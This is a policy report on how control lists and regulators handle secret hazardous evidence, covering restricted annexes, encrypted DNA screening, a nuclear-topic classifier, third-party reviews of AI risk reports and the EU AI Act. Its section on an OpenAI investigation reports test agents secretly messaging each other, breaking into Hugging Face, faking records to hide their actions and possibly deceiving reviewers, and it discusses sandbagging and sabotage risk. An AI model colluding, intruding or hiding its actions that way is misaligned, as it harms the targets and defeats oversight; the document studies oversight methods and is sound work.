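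In the solvent example, the public entry could require a licence to export the solvent in any form, and the annex would list the dangerous grades for licensing officers. Every exporter would know about the duty, but the entry would not reveal which grades to look for. Companies that sell harmless grades would need licences too. They could ask the licensing office about a particular product, but the office would have to limit such questions because enough answers would reveal the contents of the annex.

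### Lists that the public cannot read

Some lists are restricted in full. INCB keeps an International Special Surveillance List of chemicals that illicit drug makers are known to use but that the UN's 1988 drug trafficking convention doesn't control. INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted* describes the list as "Accessible to Governments only". INCB's report for 1998 already had a section on the list, and in the report for 2024, INCB's president called it "continuously updated".

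None of these documents gives a reason for restricting the list. In an earlier report on precursors, INCB said it withheld some details to avoid endangering investigations, and that concern probably applies to the list too. A public list would also show drug makers which uncontrolled chemicals could replace the controlled ones.

The EU has a similar Voluntary Monitoring List. National authorities give it only to companies they trust and ask those companies to report suspicious orders. The European Commission says its guidelines for these companies are sensitive, so it restricts them in the same way. According to Scitegrity, the proposed EU regulation would replace the list with an information repository covering controlled and uncontrolled precursors.

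The United States published its *Special Surveillance List of Chemicals, Products, Materials and Equipment* (2023) in the Federal Register, where illicit drug makers can read it as easily as suppliers can. But publication also reaches small suppliers that no authority has vetted. Nobody seems to have compared how many illegal orders each approach stops, so it is hard to say which works better.

The INCB and EU lists do not themselves ban anything, so a company can't break the law by selling a chemical on a list it has never seen. If a supplier reports an innocent order, the customer can still suffer and may never find out why.

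The list used to screen American patent applications can have harsher consequences. An inventor normally has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can delay the patent and forbid the inventor to tell anyone about the invention. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes how the patent office compares applications with a list of sensitive subjects and sends the relevant government agency any that may pose a threat. If the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the inventor receives a secrecy order and can be fined or imprisoned for breaking it.

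The government classifies the current list. It has released the 1971 version, but it answered later requests with documents that were almost entirely blacked out. The 1971 list included chemical warfare agents, which an inventor might expect, but also inflatable boats. One entry covered a weapons system with any component that "would bring about a unique result or results", which is too vague to help an inventor much.

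Nestor calculates that an average of 6,115 secrecy orders were in effect each year over a recent five-year period. Most applied to inventors who worked for the government or under a government contract. Private inventors received an average of 15 new orders a year. They can petition to have an order lifted and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but Nestor considers success unlikely because they may not know what made their invention a threat. She recommends giving inventors more notice of the subjects most likely to lead to an order.

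The inventor's duty comes from the order, not the secret list, and begins only when the order arrives. Nobody can therefore break a rule they couldn't have read, which makes the patent system easier to defend than the EU's luggage rules. Inventors still can't plan around the list, though. Someone who knew it included boats might have spent the money on another project.

### Encrypted lists

A computer can check an item against a list without showing the list to the person asking. The usual tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns any text or file into a code of fixed length. The same input always gives the same code, and even a small change to the input gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to work backwards from the code to an unknown input. Publishing a list of codes for companies to compare with their own products might therefore seem safe.

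This fails if people can guess what might be on the list. Suppose a list contains 500 chemicals from a public catalogue of ten million. An outsider can calculate the code for every chemical in the catalogue and look for matches. At one million calculations a second, that takes

10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10 seconds.

The outsider then knows all 500 names without reversing any of the codes. A longer code doesn't help, because the weakness is the small number of possible inputs.

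Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, since an outsider without the key can't calculate the right codes. But then a company can't calculate them either, and if the list keeper gives it the key, it can search the catalogue itself. SecureDNA, a free system for companies that make DNA to order, solves the problem by giving the key to separate computers called keyservers. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it works:

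1. The DNA company's software cuts a customer's order into short pieces and disguises each piece with a random number.
2. The keyservers apply the secret key to the disguised pieces and send them back.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a keyed code for each piece.
4. A database compares these codes with the keyed codes of hazardous sequences and reports any matches.
5. The database also signs a dated record of how many pieces it checked and which version of the list it used.

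Cryptographers call this an oblivious query because the keyservers process it without access to its contents. The database holds only codes, so its operators can't read the customer's order or the list. The company finds out whether the order matches and can later use the signed record to prove that it checked.

The keyservers also limit the number of queries. If they allowed an outsider 1,000 a day, querying all ten million chemicals would take 10,000 days, or more than 27 years. The designers divide the key among several keyservers so that one dishonest operator cannot misuse it. In their example, answering a query requires any three of the five keyservers.

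Baum and colleagues wanted scientists to be able to add newly discovered threats without announcing them, because publicly listing a virus reveals that experts consider it dangerous. When they tested the system on more than 67 million base pairs (the units of DNA) from real orders, every gene it refused was closely related to a listed hazard. The test is good evidence that the matching works, but all the hazards in the database at that time were public, so it doesn't show how well the system would handle disputes over a secret entry.

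Those disputes would be difficult because a customer refused over a secret entry couldn't get the explanation available for a public hazard. For a public hazard, the system shows which part of the order matched and what it matched. Legitimate researchers can get around a refusal if their laboratory's biosafety officer approves its work with a particular hazard, since SecureDNA then lets those orders through. That gets them the DNA but doesn't test whether the entry was justified.

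An encrypted list could satisfy the rule from the Heinrich case if a published law required companies to check every order against it and obey the result, because they would then know their duty without knowing what was on the list. But the method works only for items that a computer can match exactly. Someone would first have to expand a family of chemicals into its individual members, and no code can represent a purpose.

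### A shareable list for nuclear questions

People who know the hazard can sometimes write a less sensitive list for those who have to enforce it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, did this for the AI company Anthropic.

NNSA staff began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024 to see whether they would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons rather than energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the company see it.

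Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The NNSA kept its classified information secret, and Anthropic kept its users' conversations private. Anthropic wrote more than 300 artificial prompts to test the classifier, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It based them on examples from the NNSA, which checked whether the results were right.

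When the company announced the classifier in August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) gave its accuracy as 96%. Anthropic's own figures are more detailed:

| Result on the artificial prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that the classifier detected | 94.8% |
| Harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged | 0% |
| All prompts that it labelled correctly | 96.2% |

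These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, and those made up 3.8% of the whole test (3.8 ÷ 5.2 = 0.73). If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, which would be almost 4,000 false alarms in 100,000 harmless conversations.

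After Anthropic began using the classifier on real conversations, it mistakenly flagged people who were only discussing current events during a period of news about the Middle East. Anthropic says that a second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

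The NNSA's list lets a company act on secret knowledge it doesn't have. Users benefit much less, because they can't read the list and so can't argue that one of its signs is a poor indicator of danger.

### One AI entry in three versions

The methods compare as follows on the four points:

| Method | Notice to the public | Ease of enforcement | Hazard conveyed | Openness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
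| Single named item | High | High | High if the name is new | High |
| Class entry | High for specialists | Moderate; non-chemists need software | Moderate | High |
| Purpose | General | Low without evidence of intent | Almost none | High, but intent is hard to settle |
| Effect or performance | High if the test is public | Good where testing is safe | Low, unless the threshold hints at a secret result | High; anyone affected can repeat a public test |
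| Public entry, restricted annex | Good on duties, poor on details | High for officials who hold the annex | Low | Partial |
| Restricted list | None | High, but only for those who hold it | Low unless it leaks | Very low |
| Encrypted list | Only by checking an item | High for exact matches | Very low | Low for secret entries |

To see how the choice might affect an AI listing, suppose a treaty body has secret evidence that a particular training method makes AI systems much better at breaking into computer networks. It wants to control systems with that ability, and its drafters produce three versions of an entry:

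- Version A: "AI systems trained by method M on data of type D." The real entry would spell out M and D.
- Version B: "AI systems that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help."
- Version C: "AI systems that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, as shown by success in at least 20 of 100 trials of the reference test." The public rules for the test specify the time, tools and computing power that a system gets. The tasks themselves are in a restricted annex.

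Version A gives developers the clearest notice, and inspectors could enforce it by reading training records. But anyone who reads it also learns which method to use, and the entry would not cover a developer who reached the same ability in another way.

Version B reveals almost nothing and covers every training method, but a developer and a government could interpret "well-defended" very differently. The entry also leaves unclear whether a system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts "can" break into a network.

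Version C sets a numerical score that both sides can dispute. Keeping the tasks secret protects any real software flaws they contain and prevents developers from training a system to do badly on them. But a system that succeeds in 17% of attempts on average would still reach the threshold of 20 successes in 100 trials about one time in four, so its developer could become subject to the control by chance. With 1,000 trials and a threshold of 200, that would happen less than 1% of the time. The drafters should therefore require more trials, or at least a second test when the score is close.

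Version C is the best of the three, provided the restricted test can't extend the ban beyond the public wording. If a system passed because of a quirk in the tasks, its developer should be able to avoid the listing by showing that the system can't break into real networks. The entry also needs an exception based on purpose, because security companies use the same ability to find weaknesses in networks whose owners have hired them. The developer would still need someone independent to read the annex and confirm that the tasks measure what the public entry describes.

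## How can outsiders check evidence they are not allowed to read?

In the AI example, the developer could contest its listing only if someone independent read the restricted annex. The simplest way to check withheld evidence is to have a trusted person read it, but everyone else must then rely on that person's honesty and access. Other methods let more people read the evidence or use cryptography to reduce the need for trust. However, methods that require less trust usually answer narrower questions.

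### A reviewer who reads everything

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, has read confidential files at several AI companies and published its opinion of them. In 2025, Anthropic gave it a report on sabotage risk, the chance that a model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) says its reviewers received the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result, according to a summary by METR (2025).

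The public version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 omitted five passages. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were accurate. They also weighed the company's interests against the public's and checked whether any missing passage affected their disagreements with the report.

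Anthropic had attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It also thought the safety label should have included the company's operational security. Some of the information in one passage could have been published with little downside, but METR judged that none of the five would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. Only someone who had both the redacted and unredacted versions could have made these small corrections.

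Some of the withheld facts were missing even from the unredacted version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments, on whether the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed, had methodological problems. It also said that an automated scan for harmful incentives in the model's training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. METR published both facts, but it did not review whether Anthropic should have included each piece of private information in the report. A treaty body that hires a reviewer should therefore ask the reviewer to compare the report with all the evidence it received, because comparing only the redacted and unredacted versions would miss anything left out of both.

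Anthropic and METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review or veto it entirely. In the end, METR reworded one minor point. Even an unused veto matters, because readers who see only published reviews can't tell whether a harsher one exists. Anthropic reduced that problem by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants companies in future reviews to have only the power to redact.

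Another METR project had weaker protection. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with four companies. Each company could leave silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. The companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

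Repeat reviewers have an advantage over one-time reviewers because they can use confidential material they have already seen. When METR reviewed a later Anthropic report on the risks of AI automating research, it could still draw on the five redacted passages from the earlier file (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). It also assessed changes that Anthropic had not yet published, and promised a further review if the published changes differed from what it had seen enough to affect its opinion.

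But companies can still go without an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). One of Anthropic's own models did review that report, with access to internal messages, documents and code (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The model may have found mistakes, but an outsider who doubts Anthropic has little reason to trust a reviewer that Anthropic built.

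### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the records at its offices.

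METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains why its investigators stayed six days over three visits instead of the two days they had planned. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI then shared 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

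The investigators checked the larger set by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Sampling one record and checking whether another accounts for it is useful for any reviewer who receives files from an interested party. It worked here because the agents' messages and transcripts were separate records.

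The terms of the investigation were mixed:

| | What METR had | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers | No direct access to OpenAI's systems and no chance to question the main model involved |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions | OpenAI set the dates; its safeguards and its planned fixes were out of scope |
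| Publication | A right to describe the terms and to signal important redactions | OpenAI could redact any non-public information and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 |
| Money | No fee | About $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis |

The investigators used the free use for the work itself, so it differs from a fee, but they could not have read so much text in six days without it. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. METR reported that the model made errors and often took the attackers' side uncritically, and said it couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

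METR was unusually candid about a less visible conflict of interest. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a damaging report would discourage them from inviting investigators again. It said these concerns had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A reviewer who depends on being invited back has a reason to soften a doubtful sentence, even when acting in good faith, and outsiders can't see which sentences were softened.

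The Decoder reported that METR had already called for independent researchers to run or at least review such investigations. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators who stay inside a company could ask for records before anyone has chosen which ones to show them. But companies can easily withdraw their pledges, and longer access could deepen the dependence METR described. A treaty body could reduce that dependence by choosing and paying the reviewers itself, so that they could displease the company without losing their next job.

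### Vetted readers

Managed access means releasing sensitive material only to vetted people and under conditions. It lets several experts read the same evidence and dispute each other's conclusions, so outsiders don't have to rely on a single reviewer's opinion.

In October 2025 the journal Science published a paper by Bruce Wittmann and 11 colleagues about weaknesses in the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. *The Paraphrase Project* lists all the authors, including Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The team had helped fix the software before publishing, but some of the team's data could still have helped someone do harm.

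Journals expect enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for that, according to *The Tech* (2025). Horvitz recalled that the reviewers had asked for some of the sensitive details. The team then arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, to hold the material and decide who could have it.

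In a podcast by Microsoft Research, Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, another of the authors, explained how they sorted the material. They asked what someone might do with each item and whether publishing it would change the risk at all, given what was already available. This let them publish more than they had in a draft of December 2024. They put the rest into three tiers:

1. The altered protein sequences used in the study.
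2. Those sequences together with the results of screening them.
3. The software that would let someone repeat the work.

Applicants for any tier must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that approved users sign agreements tailored to the material, including nondisclosure terms. If IBBIS rejects a request, it gives its reasons and invites a reply. Microsoft's account also describes provisions for declassifying material when the risk falls, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme indefinitely.

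Several of these rules improve on arrangements elsewhere in this field. IBBIS tells refused applicants why it refused them, whereas the OPCW's rules don't require a government to explain why it classified a document. IBBIS also has a succession plan, which matters because hazardous information can stay dangerous for longer than a small nonprofit survives. It keeps the evidence for people who want to challenge the findings later, whereas the Stockholm committee's secretariat returns or destroys trade secrets after a review.

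The arrangement isn't fully independent, since IBBIS employs one of the paper's authors and Microsoft, which funds the arrangement, employs two others. A critic of the paper therefore has to apply to an organisation with some interest in the paper's reputation. The expert committee may well handle such requests fairly, but a listing body should not let a laboratory whose findings are in dispute help decide who may read them. Its nondisclosure terms should also let readers publish, without asking permission, that they could not reproduce the findings.

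Vetting takes time and money. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes an unnamed international organisation with very similar material. The organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant and pay legal fees for work on user agreements and export rules. NTI's interviewees also warned that foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and that some researchers might not give their names for fear of losing funding or facing intimidation. Those worries would be stronger in a treaty dispute, where an applicant may come from a country that opposes the listing.

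Deciding what to release was the slowest part of the DNA project. Wittmann said companies had fixed the original weakness within a week or two and the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent 18 months to two years working out how to publish. A treaty body that waits until a dispute begins to write its access rules could lose a similar amount of time.

### Fixing the evidence in advance

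Even a vetted reader may wonder whether the file has changed since the decision. A cryptographic commitment makes such changes detectable. The holder of a document publishes its hash, the short code described in the previous section. If the holder later reveals the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

If a developer commits to a test result that is either "pass" or "fail", outsiders can guess it, just as they could guess the names on a hashed list of chemicals. The developer therefore adds a salt, a long random number, before calculating the hash. A 256-bit salt has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. The developer reveals the salt only when it reveals the document. It can't use a different salt to change "fail" into "pass" later, because no known computer could find a second combination of result and salt with the same hash.

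Anthropic has used published hashes since it began finding large numbers of software flaws with its models. When it described the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic said that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have been irresponsible. It now keeps a public ledger with a hash for each flaw. Until it has notified the software's maintainers, Anthropic publishes only the hash and a date. It adds information as each flaw moves through the disclosure process.

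Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains how to check an entry. The hash covers a document that includes the project's name, the flaw's location, a technical description and the steps to reproduce the flaw. The document must follow a strict format, including a fixed order of fields with no spaces between them, because a single extra space would change the hash.

The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its hashes. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company warns that this date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. To confirm that Anthropic had found a flaw by March, a reader needs a copy of the ledger that somebody else saved in March. For a treaty listing, the secretariat could send each new hash to every government on the day it arrives, which would give nearly 200 parties their own dated copy.

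A developer could also commit to ten versions of a result and later reveal only the most flattering one. To prevent this, the rules should require one commitment for each planned test, made before the result could affect anyone's choice of what to submit. They should also require a public count of the commitments whose contents the developer has never revealed.

### A spot check

A commitment makes sampling much more useful, because the developer can't alter the files after learning which ones a reviewer wants. Suppose a developer commits to 20 test results, each with its own hash, and 4 of them are false. A reviewer chooses 5 at random and asks the developer to open them, together with the underlying logs. The chance that all 5 are genuine is

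16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16 ≈ 0.28.

The reviewer therefore picks at least one false result about 72% of the time. A sample of 10 raises that to about 96%, while half of the file stays closed. If fewer results are false, the odds are worse:

| False results among 20 | Sample of 5 includes one | Sample of 10 includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% |
| 4 | 72% | 96% |

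Sampling is good at detecting widespread falsification but is likely to miss a single false result that decides the case. If a listing depends on one result, the reviewer should examine that result and sample the rest.

If the share of false results is fixed, the chance that a random sample includes one depends little on the size of the file. When 40 of 200 results are false, a random sample of 5 includes at least one false result about 68% of the time. A treaty body could therefore check a very large file without exposing much of it, which is helpful because each opened result is a possible leak.

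The calculation assumes that the reviewer can recognise a false result. A forged score may look just like a real one unless the reviewer also has the raw logs or can repeat the test. The sample also has to be random, and the developer shouldn't pick it or know it before committing. The two sides could each commit to a secret number, then reveal both and use the sum to select the sample, so that neither could control the selection alone.

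### Repeating a test without seeing the model

The most direct way to check a result is to run the test again. A developer may not want to hand over its model, though, and a treaty body may not want to hand over test questions that contain hazardous information. A secure computing environment can keep both secret. It is a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. In a listing review, it could work like this:

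1. The developer and the treaty body agree on a program that runs the test and outputs only the score. Both inspect its code.
2. The developer loads the model in encrypted form, and the treaty body loads the questions.
3. The chip signs a statement that identifies the program it is running, so each side can confirm that the other hasn't substituted a different one.
4. The program decrypts the model and the questions inside the protected area, runs the test and releases the score.

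Outsiders no longer have to trust the developer's account of the result, but they do have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. Outsiders also need to know that the developer loaded the right model, since it could submit a weaker one. A cryptographic commitment to the model, made when the developer released it, would let the program check that the loaded model matches the released one.

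The OpenAI investigation used a much simpler arrangement, in which people visited the company and used its computers. They could run experiments on the records but couldn't rerun the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the attack and restricted access to it, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible safety measure, but it removed the best way to test an explanation of the model's behaviour. A treaty that relies on repeated tests would have to require developers to preserve a listed model securely.

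SecureDNA already compares DNA orders in encrypted form, and its software was still free to use in April 2026, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. But matching a piece of DNA against a list takes far less computing than running a large AI model through a long test.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets one side convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s, and in 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a way to use it to verify nuclear warheads for arms control.

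Nuclear weapons inspectors face a problem similar to that of checking a listing based on hazardous evidence. They want to confirm that a warhead brought for dismantling is genuine, but must not learn its design. They first choose a reference warhead, for example at random from a deployed missile. They then pass neutrons through both objects and count how many reach each of many detectors. Those counts would form a picture of the warhead, so the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count that hides the picture.

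Suppose a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach a certain detector. The owner starts that detector's count at 700 so that it finishes at 1,000, and sets up every other detector to finish at 1,000 too. The inspector sees the same number everywhere and learns only that the object matches. A fake that let 380 neutrons through would produce 1,080 on that detector.

The owner could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake, so the owner must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the reference warhead and which on the other object. A set prepared for the fake gives the wrong total on the real warhead, so the owner escapes detection half the time at best. After five rounds, the chance of escaping every time is at most 1 in 32.

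A developer could in principle use a mathematical version to prove that a model it had committed to achieved a certain score on a certain test, without revealing the model, but this would take a lot of computing. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that they could prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) in under 15 minutes. That was impressive for a model of that size, but many of the transcripts that METR read at OpenAI were millions of words or word fragments long, and an AI model performs a further calculation for each one it writes. Proving a whole hacking test this way looks impractical for now.

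METR's reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 depended on people reading files and asking questions. A treaty body would therefore do better to test secure environments and zero-knowledge proofs than to rely on them in a listing today.

### Unaltered data and sound tests

A cryptographic commitment can show that nobody has changed a result, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a computer calculated it correctly, but neither shows that the test measured what its designers intended.

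| Method | Whom outsiders must trust | Can it detect altered data? | Can it find a badly designed test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reviewer | The reviewer, and whoever supplies the files | Sometimes | Yes, if the reviewer has the expertise |
| Vetted readers | Whoever chooses the readers and supplies the files | Sometimes | Yes, and readers can check one another |
| Commitment with sampling | Whoever made the original record | Yes, for changes made after the commitment | No |
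| Secure environment | The chip maker, and whoever loads the model | Yes, by repeating the test | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Almost nobody, if the mathematics and software are sound | Yes, for the calculation it covers | No |

Outsiders can verify a test score and still misjudge what it means. ExploitGym is the hacking test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. Its designers estimate that between 30% and 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the way the test requires, so a model that completed every possible task would score only 60% to 70%. If a developer proved that its model scored 65%, a government that didn't know about the impossible tasks would badly underestimate the model.

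The original record can also be false before anyone commits to it. METR estimated that in at least 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had faked entries in small experiments with disguising what they were doing. A hash calculated after the attack would have preserved the fake entries. For AI evidence, the commitment has to come from a logging system that the model can't alter and cover each action as it happens.

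## What evidence about AI capabilities is withheld today, and under what rules?

No treaty lists AI models yet, but the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to publish a list of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties to address dangers including cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Most of the evidence for listing a model comes from its developer, which usually wants to keep part of it secret.

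### How a model gets onto the EU list

A model can qualify in two ways under *Article 51* of the Act. It may have "high impact capabilities", judged with benchmarks and other technical tools. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a threshold the European Commission says is under review. Alternatively, the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

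Annex XIII sets out the criteria for such a decision. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, they include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computing used in training, the results of capability tests, and the number of users. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

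Companies often keep the first three figures secret. They are related, so an entry on the list could give a little away. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) of data. Suppose a company has revealed that its model has 100 billion parameters, and the Commission lists the model because of its computing. A rival can work out that the training data came to at least

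10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about 17 trillion. This is only a minimum, so the rival learns little. A listing based on test results wouldn't reveal even that.

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure for classifying a model as posing systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will, and include the information that demonstrates this. The developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the arguments aren't well enough substantiated, the Commission rejects them and the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model without having been notified.

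In the Kadi case, the EU's highest court put the burden of proof on the authority that made the listing. Article 52 puts it on the developer once a model meets the capability condition. Placing the burden on the developer is easier to defend here, because the developer holds the evidence and knows everything in its own notification. The developer's position is weaker if the Commission starts the process itself. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models. A developer could face a designation based partly on a complaint from someone whose identity the Commission wants to protect.

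A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months, and again six months after any refusal. The developer must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission only has to take the request into account. Article 52 offers no similar route to a developer whose model met the capability condition and who argued unsuccessfully that it was an exception. It also doesn't let a rival or an academic ask the Commission to reconsider a model it has left off its list.

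### The missing list

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but by late November 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published the list, so the public appears to have no official record of which models are on it.

Article 52 allows the Commission to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets when it publishes the list. That could justify leaving technical details out of an entry, but omitting the name of a model already on sale is harder to justify. The case for withholding the name is stronger before release. A developer may know months ahead that its model will cross the threshold, so a prompt entry could reveal the model's existence to competitors.

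The Commission may also have prioritised other work. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) describes an internal document in which the Commission gave lower priority to several sets of implementing rules, including the criteria for designating a model. This might explain a shortage of designations under Annex XIII, but not why no models that crossed the computing threshold are listed, because the Commission needs no further criteria to list those.

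The Commission's investigations give some hints about which companies it is watching. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and that its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name any recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other companies during tests.

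Those requests suggest that the Commission regards both companies' models as posing systemic risks, because most of the Act's safety duties apply only to such models. But a request doesn't put them on a public list, so a business that builds on one of them still can't look up the model's status.

### What a developer can read

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, sets detailed procedural rules for evaluations of models and for proceedings that could end in a fine, but not for designation under Article 52. A developer that disputes a designation must rely on more general EU law, including the right to see its own file, which the regulation's preamble cites. The rules for fines are still the best indication of how the Commission might handle secret evidence about a model.

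A developer can't see the file until the Commission sends its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. On request, the Commission must give the developer every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages redacted.

The developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest of the Commission's file without redactions. The developer has to name them beforehand, they can't be its employees, and they may not tell the developer what they read. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must report it and confirm that they no longer have the documents. The Commission can give access electronically or only at its own premises. These rules are much like the protective orders in American trade cases, but they also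 admit technical experts, who can understand a model evaluation better than most lawyers can.

The advisers have one week to ask the Commission to give the developer a non-confidential version of a further document. They have to show that the developer can't defend itself properly without it. A week is very little time to review a file with thousands of pages of test logs.

Access doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents or those of the scientific panel that advises it. The Commission may use these documents to prove an infringement, and would then presumably have to disclose the relevant parts. In exceptional circumstances, it can also withhold or redact other documents, even from the outside advisers.

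The Commission may require companies that supply documents to justify each confidentiality claim, provide a redacted version and briefly describe what each redaction covers. If a company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. It can also reject a claim or decide that the need to disclose the information outweighs the claim. The company then has a week to object, and the Commission can overrule the objection in a reasoned decision. The OPCW has no such power over a government's documents.

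These rules fit trade secrets better than hazardous information. When the Commission decides whether to withhold a document from the outside advisers, it weighs the developer's right to be heard against the harm to "the party that submitted the documents". The test doesn't mention harm to anyone else. If a rival laboratory submitted a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a dangerous virus, disclosing it might endanger other people without harming the laboratory.

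The Commission could try to protect a hazardous transcript under Article 78, the EU AI Act's general confidentiality rule. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* shows that trade secrets and source code come first on the rule's list of protected interests. The European Commission's *Recital 167* also mentions public and national security and classified information, so an official could withhold the transcript on security grounds. But the procedural rules don't explain how to weigh the danger of disclosure against the developer's right to reply.

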